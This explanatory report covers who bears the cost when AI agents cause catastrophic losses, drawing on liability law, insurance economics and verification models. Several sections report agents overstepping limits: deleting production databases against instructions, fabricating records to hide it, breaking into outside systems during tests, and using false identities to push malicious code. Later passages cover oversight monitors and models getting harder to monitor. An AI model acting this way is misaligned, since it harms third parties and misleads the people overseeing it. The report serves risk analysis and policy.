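# Insurance, liability and verification for catastrophic failures of AI agents, and who bears the cost

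## What are tail risks from AI agents, and what tools exist to manage them?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts toward a given goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to place orders, move money, change software and deal with customers. A tail risk is the risk of a loss that is very unlikely in any one year but very large if it happens. Most mistakes by agents cost little, and the companies that run them absorb the cost, but a rare failure could cost more than the responsible company is worth. Societies have long managed such risks with liability law, insurance and verification. For agents, verification means establishing how they behave through tests, audits, logs, monitoring and human review.

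### The chain of parties

The developer trains the underlying AI model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the largest developers. The deployer uses an agent in its own business or sells it as part of a product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study by insurers, brokers, academics and staff of AI companies, splits this role in two and calls the seller a "downstream developer". The user gives the agent its instructions, and may work for the deployer or be one of its customers. A third party is someone harmed who had no contract with the developer or deployer.

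An accident in April 2026 involved most of these parties. A coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records the deletion in a public register of AI incidents. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor sold the coding agent built on it, and PocketOS used the agent, so the case had two deployers, Cursor and PocketOS. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that some of PocketOS's customers, the rental businesses, could barely operate during an outage of more than 30 hours, though the data was eventually recovered. Someone waiting to collect a rental that day had no contract with Anthropic, Cursor or PocketOS, and would count as a third party.

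Parties to a contract can agree in advance who will bear a loss, but a third party harmed by an agent has to rely on the law. The agent itself cannot be held liable. Li points out in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an article for actuaries, that agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction and that the law attributes their acts to their owners. But "owner" is ambiguous when one developer and two deployers are involved, and a court may have to choose among them.

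### Everyday losses and tail losses

Most failures of AI agents are small. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database despite instructions to change nothing, and made up about 4,000 records to cover the gap. Li imagines an insurance claims adjuster's agent misreading a shared inbox and sending a binding settlement offer to the wrong person. Trout and colleagues think a healthy insurance market can and should handle losses like these. These losses are frequent and modest, and they seldom hit several companies at once.

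Tail losses lack those properties. A flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of companies at once, because three developers supply more than 80% of deployments. Insurers call the danger of many claims from one cause accumulation risk. Agents could also damage critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a payment system, by mistake or at an attacker's direction. The extreme case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Some experts warn that this could end in human extinction, which no institution can insure against.

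The two kinds of risk need different treatment even when they have the same *expected loss*, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and so does a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing $10 billion. A company worth $50 million can pay for the first loss but not the second. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof.

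The two kinds of loss may also be moving in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew about four and a half times each year. Over two years, incidents therefore rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. They warn that the data are noisy and that the incident index combines very different events. Over much the same period, the worst individual cases became more serious, from the Air Canada refund in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The evidence for this second trend is a short list of examples, some of them pending lawsuits, and a chatbot that only answers questions is hardly an agent. Still, the falling rate should not reassure us about tail risk, because it reflects almost entirely small incidents and provides very little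 information about large ones.

Insurers call a loss a catastrophe when it reaches roughly hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues expect a loss in the low tens of billions to strain private insurance markets without exceeding their capacity. They expect virtually no private cover above $50 billion, and call events of that size "societal-scale". For comparison, they estimate that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world, caused tens of billions of dollars in US losses. Their figures are about $150 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion for the COVID-19 pandemic, both in 2026 dollars.

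These thresholds are rules of thumb, and the comparisons mix different kinds of loss. Lives and property account for only about $56 billion of the $150 billion for 2001, and most of the rest is lost economic activity. On direct damage alone, the attacks only just exceed the $50 billion threshold. The study's worst case has a similar gap, with an AI disaster that causes some $100 billion of direct damage reducing US output by several trillion dollars over five years. That estimate relies on an analogy with modelled cyber catastrophes, because nobody has yet built equivalent models for agents. The position of the ceiling also deserves some scepticism, because some of the study's authors work for insurers, which would gain if governments took on the largest losses, but the existence of a ceiling is much harder to dispute.

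### The incidents of 2026

No recorded agent failure comes near these sums. Attacks that could spread through populations of agents have so far appeared only in demonstrations, according to Trout and colleagues. In the summer of 2026, however, at least four organisations disclosed that agents under test had acted against parties outside the tests. At one of them, Meta, a testing error gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute described their cases at length. Their agents were all working on computer-security exercises, with some of the usual safeguards switched off.

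In the first case to come to light, OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during internal tests in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents obtained limited private data, and that OpenAI's own customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, is consistent with OpenAI's account. It describes access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies rely on. At that date Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data.

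The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments, had realised that the environments were connected to the internet. In one incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful program that the model had published ran on 15 outside systems. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had noticed anything.

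Anthropic later revised this account. It found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had been told they were in a simulation, but it later concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to discount evidence that the targets were real. It also reported that one model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and it found no sign that the models had pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

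The British disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, although a few actions had limited effects. It added that in several cases human vigilance only narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

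These incidents establish that agents can harm strangers in ways that nobody instructed, but they don't show how often this will happen in commercial use, which is what an insurer would most like to know. AISI had left internet access open on purpose, and it says that it cannot tell how likely such conduct is outside tests. The causes also differed. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together several distinct failures, and that the common one was a lack of monitoring.

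They also fit awkwardly into the chain of parties. Anthropic's case had a developer, a testing contractor and several victims, but no deployer or customer. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That commitment covers engineering and leaves open who would owe damages.

### What liability, insurance and verification do

Liability rules determine who pays for a loss, which would otherwise stay with whoever suffers it. Under a rule of *negligence*, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A deployer that let an untested agent move other people's money would owe damages for a misdirected payment, but one that had tested the agent properly would not. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm whether or not it was careless, so even the deployer that ran every sensible test would owe damages. Strict liability therefore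 moves the cost of accidents that reasonable care does not prevent from the victim to the company.

Insurance spreads losses across many policyholders and puts a price on their risk, called the *premium*. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding a deleted database. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. If a thousand deployers each face the 1% yearly chance of a $1 million accident described above, an insurer might charge each of them $14,000, or $14 million in total. It would expect about ten claims, costing $10 million, and the other $4 million would pay for staff, profit and the capital held for bad years. This works as long as the accidents are independent. If all thousand deployers rely on one model and its failure causes an accident at each of them, the claims come to $1 billion.

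Insurers protect themselves mainly through policy limits and reinsurance. A *policy limit* is the most an insurer will pay. If a deployer with a $1 million limit causes a $5 million accident, it must pay the other $4 million itself. *Reinsurance* is insurance for insurers. An insurer that has promised a bank $100 million of cover might bear the first $20 million of any loss and pay a reinsurer to take on the remaining $80 million.

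Insurance can also change how people behave and who buys it. *Moral hazard* is the tendency to take more risk once somebody else will pay for the losses, as when a newly insured deployer dismisses the employee who used to approve large transfers. *Adverse selection* occurs when a single price attracts the riskiest customers. Suppose half of all deployers are careful, with an expected loss of $5,000 a year, and the other half are careless, with an expected loss of $15,000. A premium of $10,000, the average, is a bad deal for the careful deployers. They leave, and the insurer now collects $10,000 from customers who cost it $15,000 each.

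Verification can ease both problems, because an insurer that can tell careful deployers from careless ones can charge them different prices, and one that keeps checking will notice when a safeguard disappears. Trout and colleagues describe two customer-service agents that offer financial advice and look alike from outside. If only one has output filters and a human supervisor, their risks differ enormously. Insurers often lack this information today. Li observes that agents leave a thin audit trail and do not behave the same way each time, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an agent did, and harder to price what it might do next.

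Verification can prevent harm directly, as when the volunteer in AISI's test refused the malicious code. More often it reveals harm, and liability and insurance depend on that because a victim who does not know of an intrusion cannot sue over it or claim on a policy. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only because Anthropic had kept records of its tests and went back to read them. Even a large search can miss incidents. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and overlooked one. A later review of some 481 million records found no others as serious. Reviews on that scale cost money, and much of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays for them.

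## Why might firms spend too little on verification?

A company will usually pay to check its AI agents only if the checks save it more than they cost. But its own savings can be far smaller than the total savings to society. A company that would go bankrupt after a large accident does not expect to pay for all the damage, and a company that invents a better test for agents often cannot charge the rivals who copy it. Economists analyzed the bankruptcy problem in the 1980s, using examples such as nuclear plants and underinsured drivers.

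### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models a firm with assets y that can make an accident less likely by taking care. Care costs x, the chance of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm H to victims. Society does best when the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, is as small as possible. But a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm can lose only y. Under strict liability, such a firm, if *risk-neutral* (caring only about its average result), therefore minimises x + p(x)y and takes too little care. The poorer the firm, the less care it takes, and below some level of assets it takes none.

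Suppose a deployer with $50 million of assets runs agents that have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $2 billion loss to third parties. Society's expected loss is $2 million a year, but the firm's is only $50,000 because it cannot lose more than it has. A check that costs $400,000 a year and halves the chance of the accident would save society $1 million a year, more than it costs, but would save the firm only $25,000, so the firm declines it. The firm's *internalised share*, the fraction of the harm it expects to pay for, is 2.5%. It would need $800 million of assets to break even on the check.

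The same gap distorts the decision to use agents at all. These agents cause $2 million a year of expected harm, so if they earn the firm $1 million a year and benefit nobody else, society would be better off without them. The firm will still run them because it expects to pay $50,000.

Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care is then not liable. If courts treated the $400,000 check as part of reasonable care, buying it would remove all of the firm's expected liability instead of half. A firm with $400 million of assets would then buy the check, though the firm in the example still would not. Shavell's ranking of the two rules depends on his assumption that care is effort that uses up no cash. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, reaches the opposite ranking for care that costs money.

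*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews another complication, which is that care is slightly cheaper for a firm with few assets. If an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on care would have gone to victims anyway. In the example, this discount is about $200 a year, far too little to change the decision. Shavell thinks the effect matters less the rarer the accident.

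A firm in this position has little reason to insure itself either. At a fair price, full cover for the $2 billion loss would cost $2 million a year, and $1.95 million of that would pay for harm that the firm would otherwise leave with its victims, so a risk-neutral firm would buy no cover. Governments can require firms to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that compulsory insurance can weaken the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes.

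The larger the loss, the more AI companies are judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's argument to companies that sell AI legal help, many of which are young, have limited funds and cap their liability in their terms of service. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, while many AI startups plausibly could not. Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and Anthropic, one of the companies whose ability to pay was in doubt, has grown enormously since then. Small developers and ordinary deployers are now more likely to be judgment-proof than the largest AI companies.

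### A model of unverified work

Bankruptcy is only one reason why a firm's internalised share may be below one. Victims may not discover who harmed them, or may each lose too little to sue. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put all such reasons into a single model of an economy in which agents do more and more of the work. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks.) They argue that the cost of getting an agent to do a task keeps falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human experts. Firms will therefore be tempted to use agents whose work nobody has checked. The harm from this is

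X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

The model uses these symbols, with some of the notation simplified here:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The amount of work done by agents |
| s | The verifiable share: the fraction of that work that people can affordably check |
| τ (tau) | Alignment: how closely agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1 |
| X | Work that is both unchecked and contrary to what people intended |
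| B | A firm's verification budget: the most it will pay to check a task |
| C(B) | The firm's total spending on verification at that budget |
| ℓ | What the firm pays for each unit of X, through damages, premiums or lost reputation |
| v and V | One deployer's verification effort, and the total effort of all deployers |
| κ(v) (kappa) | The cost of effort v to the deployer |
| ϑ (theta) | The internalised share |

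If agents carry out 1,000 tasks, people can affordably check 60% of them, and alignment is 0.9, then X is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 tasks. X would be zero if people could affordably check every task or if agents always did what people intended.

A task counts as verifiable if checking it costs less than B. Catalini and colleagues calculate the cost of a check by multiplying an expert's wage by the time the true result takes to emerge, then dividing by the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a startup investment may take years to prove good or bad. Somebody has to answer for the investment throughout that time, so it is very expensive to verify under this formula, even if reading the paperwork takes an hour.

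The firm chooses B to minimise its spending on verification plus what it pays for harm:

C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s(B))L

The firm raises its verification budget until another dollar of checking saves only one dollar in payments for harm. In symbols, C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L s′(B), where the prime means the effect of a small increase in the budget. The firm checks more if it has to pay more for harm or uses more agents, and less if its agents are better aligned.

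In the example above, raising the verifiable share from 60% to 70% would reduce X from 40 tasks to 30. If each bad task costs society $10,000, the improvement is worth $100,000. A firm that expects to pay only $2,000 for each bad task would save $20,000, so it would spend no more than that on the improvement. If it had to pay the full $10,000, it would spend up to $100,000, the improvement's full value to society.

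This model assumes steady losses, so it is less useful for tail risk. X grows in proportion to the amount of unchecked work, so 40 mistaken refunds count the same as 40 failures at a power station. The formula also puts no cap on what a firm can pay. Shavell's older model is a better guide to rare, ruinous losses, and the example of the $50 million firm shows how low ℓ can fall even when the law makes a company liable for everything.

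### Harm to others and knowledge for rivals

Catalini and colleagues also argue that verification is a *public good*, something that benefits people who did not pay for it. When one deployer checks its agents, it creates tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other deployers can use. Their condition for how much effort each deployer will make is

κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L × ∂s/∂V

The left side is the cost of slightly more effort. The right side is the harm that effort prevents, multiplied by ϑ, the fraction of harm the deployer pays for. Effort is best for society when ϑ equals 1, and it falls short whenever ϑ is lower. On this account, making deployers pay for all the harm would end the shortfall.

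But the condition does not follow from the paper's own assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume a "continuum" of deployers, which means infinitely many, each too small to affect the total. They also assume that effort improves verification only by raising that total. A deployer that doubles its effort therefore leaves V unchanged, gains nothing and bears the whole cost. Its best choice is to make no effort, even if ϑ is 1.

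The result is less extreme with a finite number of deployers. If there are 100 equal deployers, each liable for all the harm its own agents cause, each has a hundredth of the socially optimal incentive. The published condition would hold if every deployer paid the fraction ϑ of the harm caused by all deployers together. With 100 deployers and ϑ equal to 1, they would pay 100 times the total harm, which no ordinary liability rule would require. The paper's prose is more accurate than its formula, since it describes each deployer as capturing only a sliver of the benefit of its effort.

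More realistically, a deployer's effort both improves its own checks and adds to what everyone knows. Full liability gives the deployer the right reward for improving its own checks but no reward for helping its rivals. The $400,000 check in the earlier example protects only people whom that firm might harm. If the firm had to pay the full $2 billion, for instance through insurance, the check would save it $1 million, so the firm would buy it.

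Now suppose that the firm could develop a new kind of test for $3 million. The test would reduce the firm's own expected harm by $1 million and the expected harm from each of nine rivals by $500,000, for a total benefit of $5.5 million. The test would be worth its cost to society, but a fully liable firm would not develop it because the firm itself would save only $1 million. If all ten firms split the cost, each would pay $300,000 and benefit overall, but each would benefit more if the other nine paid for the test. Liability cannot solve this problem, but joint funding, public grants or a fee for using the test might.

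It is uncertain how much verification knowledge spreads to rivals. A firm can keep a test secret or sell it, and many checks are useful only for one company's own software. Trout expects large spillovers because safety research consists mostly of ideas, which are easy to copy. That is a reasonable inference from other kinds of research rather than a measurement. Trout also points out that a serious accident at one AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company's caution protects its competitors too.

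### Can machines do the checking?

Catalini and colleagues assume that verification needs human time. They accept that firms could use AI to check AI instead, at a cost that would fall as computing power grew. But if the agent and the checker have learned from similar data, they may share blind spots, so the checker approves the agent's mistakes and the firm becomes falsely confident. The model therefore assumes that AI checking multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from human intentions by a factor "much greater than one". Catalini and colleagues don't estimate this factor, though much of their pessimism about automated checking depends on it.

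Machine checking can work well in mathematics. If a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step using fixed logical rules, so the check does not share an AI model's blind spots. Catalini and colleagues allow for such cases, which they call "easy verification", citing proofs and protein structures as examples.

Verification is easy only when someone can state exactly what counts as correct. A deployer can write ordinary software that stops an agent from sending more than $10,000 without approval. It is much harder to write a rule that recognises whether a $9,000 payment was what the customer wanted. Still, limits on amounts, access and deletion could prevent many of the worst accidents without any need to judge whether every decision was wise.

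Automated auditing lies between these cases. AISI built an automated monitor to search its test records for cheating. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on known cases of cheating to estimate how many it missed. This takes human work, but the work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of records. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Researchers could use the same method to measure the penalty instead of assuming it, by comparing how often human and AI checkers miss the same known failures.

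Evidence also suggests that checking will become harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident could each become less reliable. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Monitors therefore lose some of the best evidence about what an agent is trying to do.

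The link to human time therefore looks too rigid where a firm can state a clear rule, and more plausible where success depends on unwritten intentions. The price of checking matters as much as its quality. If automation cut the cost of the $400,000 check to $20,000, even the firm with $50 million of assets would buy it without any change in the law.

### Reputation, customers and a firm's own losses

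The example so far assumes that the $50 million firm checks its agents only to avoid paying damages. Real firms have other reasons, and these may already be enough. The firm needs only another $375,000 a year of benefit to make the check worthwhile. It might find that in its own operations, because the same logs and approval steps that could stop a $2 billion accident also catch wrong orders, mistaken refunds and deleted files. PocketOS, for example, had reason to protect its database from a coding agent even without the threat of a lawsuit. A deployer that buys checks to prevent its own everyday losses may also protect strangers.

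Customers also push firms to make their agents reliable. Unreliable agents are hard to sell for important work, and Trout argues that a company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors. When buyers can judge how safe a product is, they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the seller a reason to take care even if the law never makes it pay damages. Some economic studies have found that greater liability does little or nothing for product safety, as one would expect if the market already gave sellers enough reason to make their products safe.

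Firms also protect their reputations. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) examines how share prices responded when British regulators announced penalties for financial misconduct between 2001 and January 2011. The regulators normally made a single announcement, after they had settled the fine and any compensation, so any fall in the company's value beyond those payments was a fairly clean measure of lost reputation. The sample excludes cases in which the news had leaked or the payment was unclear. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, and it did not simply reflect profits that firms lost by ending the misconduct. Losses on that scale give a company a strong reason to behave well even when fines are small.

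A firm's owners may also have more to lose than its present assets, because bankruptcy would cost them its future profits. If the owners of the $50 million firm valued those profits at $750 million, an accident would cost them $800 million, and the $400,000 check would just pay for itself. Many AI startups have few assets but valuations well above $800 million, so their owners have more at stake than their balance sheets show. Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is probably not the main distortion among leading AI developers, and doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

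Some safeguards have improved quickly. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system was still vulnerable, and protection varied between companies. The improvement concerns deliberate misuse, and it is unclear from this result whether customers, regulators or the companies' own concerns brought it about. But it shows that developers will spend money on safety without a rule that makes them pay for every accident.

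These arguments are strongest for harm to customers and weakest for harm to third parties. Armour and colleagues found no fall in share prices when the victims did not trade with the firm, such as people harmed by money laundering. Earlier American studies had found small and insignificant losses in such cases. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that regulators should therefore impose much larger penalties for wrongs to third parties.

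That finding may not fully apply to AI accidents. Money laundering gives a bank's customers little reason to fear for their own deposits, but an agent that disabled a stranger's power supply might alarm everyone who used the same agent, and they could stop using it to protect themselves. However, they would first have to learn of the accident and trace it to the right company, and by then the harm would have happened.

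Tail risk weakens the other incentives too. A firm can learn from everyday failures which checks work, but an accident with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year will probably never happen during the firm's life. Customers may not reward precautions against rare accidents if those precautions do little to prevent ordinary mistakes, as with testing whether a model could help with a major cyberattack. Fear of bankruptcy can also make a firm less careful. Trout describes a model by the economists Evans and Gilpatric in which a firm that is more likely to fail from low profits than from an accident takes even less care than we would expect from its limited assets alone. A startup that is losing money and racing for customers may be such a firm.

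The available survey and spending data are not enough to determine how large the shortfall is. In one survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority, up from 68% a year earlier. When the question included unfair or biased AI among its examples, about the same share wanted more priority, but fewer chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. A change of wording is weak evidence for that, and the question was about research across the whole field, not what deployers spend on checking their agents.

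Spending figures are even less direct evidence. Trout reports an estimate that OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, more than half its budget. The estimate divides this spending into computing, salaries and data, with no separate figure for safety. Trout also cites press reports that leading companies had rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or run them only after releasing a model. Those reports are consistent with underspending, but they do not show how much more testing would have been worth its cost.

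The 2026 incidents suggest that firms can also omit checks by oversight rather than by choice. Anthropic could have afforded to confirm that its test environments had no internet access, and it had an obvious interest in doing so, but it overlooked the problem. Higher liability would reduce such failures only if it made firms look harder for checks they had missed.

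## Who is legally liable when an AI agent causes a disaster?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a liability law written specifically for AI agents. People harmed by an agent must rely on rules that courts and legislatures made for careless people, employees and faulty goods, and those rules can lead to very different outcomes for the same accident.

Suppose the deployer from the earlier example, which has $50 million of assets, sells an agent that maintains its customers' software. The agent runs on a model from a much richer developer. While fixing one customer's program, it publishes a faulty update that erases data at 3,000 businesses that have never dealt with either company. Each business loses $500,000, for a total of $1.5 billion. Another 5,000 firms that depend on those businesses lose $100,000 of income each, which brings the total to $2 billion. If only the deployer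 is liable, the 3,000 businesses can recover at most about three cents per dollar lost. Whether they can recover much more depends on whether the developer is also liable.

### Proving carelessness

To win a negligence claim, a victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if American courts see AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Without strict liability, the 3,000 businesses would have to identify a lapse in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

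Negligence by the deployer might be quite easy to show, for example if it let the agent publish updates without human approval. Negligence by the developer is harder to show, because the developer did not choose the agent's permissions and may have tested its model as thoroughly as its competitors did. Calo points out that norms of reasonable practice in AI safety are still emerging, so a court has few standards for judging the developer's conduct.

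The businesses would not necessarily have to explain what happened inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the circumstances alone. But a red light is an unusually clear rule, and the inference is less useful when several companies shaped the agent's behaviour, because a court could be sure that somebody was careless without knowing who. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts let a jury decide such cases without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime. This would be a development in negligence law, and victims cannot yet count on it.

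Companies are unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. California's AB 316 bars that defence. Humanoid Liability, a website on robot law, notes that defendants may still argue that the AI did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that they took ordinary care.

Courts have not yet settled how these rules apply to the incidents of 2026. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by an American law firm, describes two lawsuits against OpenAI. A non-profit sued under California's computer-fraud and unfair-competition laws, and Florida's attorney general is seeking an injunction. Neither plaintiff is a business trying to recover its own losses, although OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activity.

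### Employee or tool?

When an employee carelessly injures someone at work, the employer usually has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. Applying it to AI agents would help the 3,000 businesses because they would not need to prove that the deployer itself did anything wrong.

A careful employer is still liable for harm caused by a careless employee, but American law does not clearly extend this rule to software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. Dickinson Wright concludes that this hurts companies, because a deployer cannot claim that its software was acting on its own. But it also denies victims the rule that would have served them best, because a company that uses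 a tool carefully is normally not liable for an accident with it.

Even if a court treated the agent like an employee, it would still have to decide whether the agent had behaved carelessly. Judges compare employees with a reasonable person in the same job, but they have no established standard for software that is much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

Cases about an agent's promises are easier. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which electronic agents can bind a company to a contract that no human reviewed, and a Canadian tribunal reached a similar result when it held Air Canada to what its chatbot had told a customer about refunds. Those rules protect people who deal with the agent, but the 3,000 businesses made no deal with it.

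### Is an AI model a product?

Product liability is another way to hold the developer liable. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product to bystanders as well as buyers, and for some kinds of defect the bystander does not need to prove carelessness. But American courts developed these rules for physical goods and have often treated software as a service or as information.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over an AI chatbot to proceed. The ruling came early in the case and does not bind other courts. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that an AI system can keep changing after its release, which makes it hard to apply a law that assumes a fixed design.

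A victim who persuades a court that the model is a product usually still has to show that its design was defective. In many states this means identifying a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, which in practice can be much like proving negligence. The 3,000 businesses would need experts who could describe a better way to train or restrict a model that its own developer does not fully understand.

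Some agents may also fall outside product liability because nobody sold them. Ramakrishnan lists internal use and open-source release among the areas where product liability has limited scope. It would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

### Shared fault, lost income and criminals

Suppose the 3,000 businesses prove that both companies were careless, and a court puts 80% of the blame on the deployer and 20% on the developer. Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own share. The developer pays $300 million, while the deployer owes $1.2 billion but can pay only $50 million. The victims recover $350 million, or 23% of their loss. Under *joint and several liability*, they can collect the whole $1.5 billion from either company, so the developer has to cover what the deployer cannot pay. Many American states have restricted joint and several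 liability, so the result may depend on where the victims sue.

The 5,000 firms that lost only income would probably recover none of their combined $500 million in losses. In negligence cases, American courts generally refuse to compensate strangers to the defendant for purely financial loss, partly because one accident can disrupt an almost unlimited number of businesses. If a ship damages a bridge, the bridge's owner can claim for repairs, but a shop that loses customers while the bridge is closed usually cannot claim for lost sales.

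It could remove much more, depending on whether a court treats erased data as damaged property. Courts have disagreed on this. If the data counts as property, the 3,000 businesses can claim for it and for the resulting lost sales. If not, their $1.5 billion may count as purely financial loss too. The question matters a great deal for AI agents, which act mostly on data and money. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial harm when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing.

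If a thief had stolen a customer's password and told the agent to publish the harmful update, the thief would be liable but might be impossible to find, and could hardly pay $1.5 billion. Both companies would argue that the thief's decision caused the loss. That argument is weaker if the crime was foreseeable and a reasonable safeguard would have prevented it, much as a landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable after a burglary. After the disclosures of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen hacking by an agent.

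### How contracts move the bill

The developer and deployer usually agree in advance how to divide such losses between themselves. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Contracts can also include a *liability cap*, which limits what one party can recover from the other, and an *indemnity*, a promise to repay the other party if someone else sues it.

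Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at the fees it received over the past year. If an AI developer's terms include such a cap, the deployer paid it $2 million that year, and the victims sue only the deployer, the deployer can recover at most $2 million from the developer, however faulty the model was.

An indemnity can instead shift losses from the developer to the deployer. If the victims win $300 million from the developer, and the deployer has promised to indemnify it, the developer can demand that money from the deployer. But the deployer has already spent its $50 million on its own share, so the developer still has to pay the victims and is left with a claim against a bankrupt company. Indemnities can therefore shift everyday losses to a small deployer quite reliably, but very little of a catastrophic loss.

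Neither clause binds the 3,000 businesses, because a contract cannot take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. They can sue the developer for the full amount even if its contract with the deployer caps every claim at $2 million. The cap can still hurt them indirectly. Without it, the bankrupt deployer might have had a large claim against the developer, and the proceeds would have gone to the deployer's creditors, including the businesses.

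According to a comment in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, people concerned about AI safety underestimate contracts, which can help with some harms to third parties. For instance, a large customer might require the deployer to keep a human in charge of every published update, which would also benefit third parties. The comment acknowledges that contracts do not deal with catastrophic harm.

### The law in the European Union

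The EU has replaced its 1985 product liability rules with Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts are still divided on that question. A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but does not have to prove carelessness. Axios expects the change to make it easier for people to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

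The directive also makes these things easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or its link to the damage is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a victim could sue both the developer of the model and the deployer that built it into an agent. They are jointly and severally liable, and neither can exclude its liability to the victim by contract.

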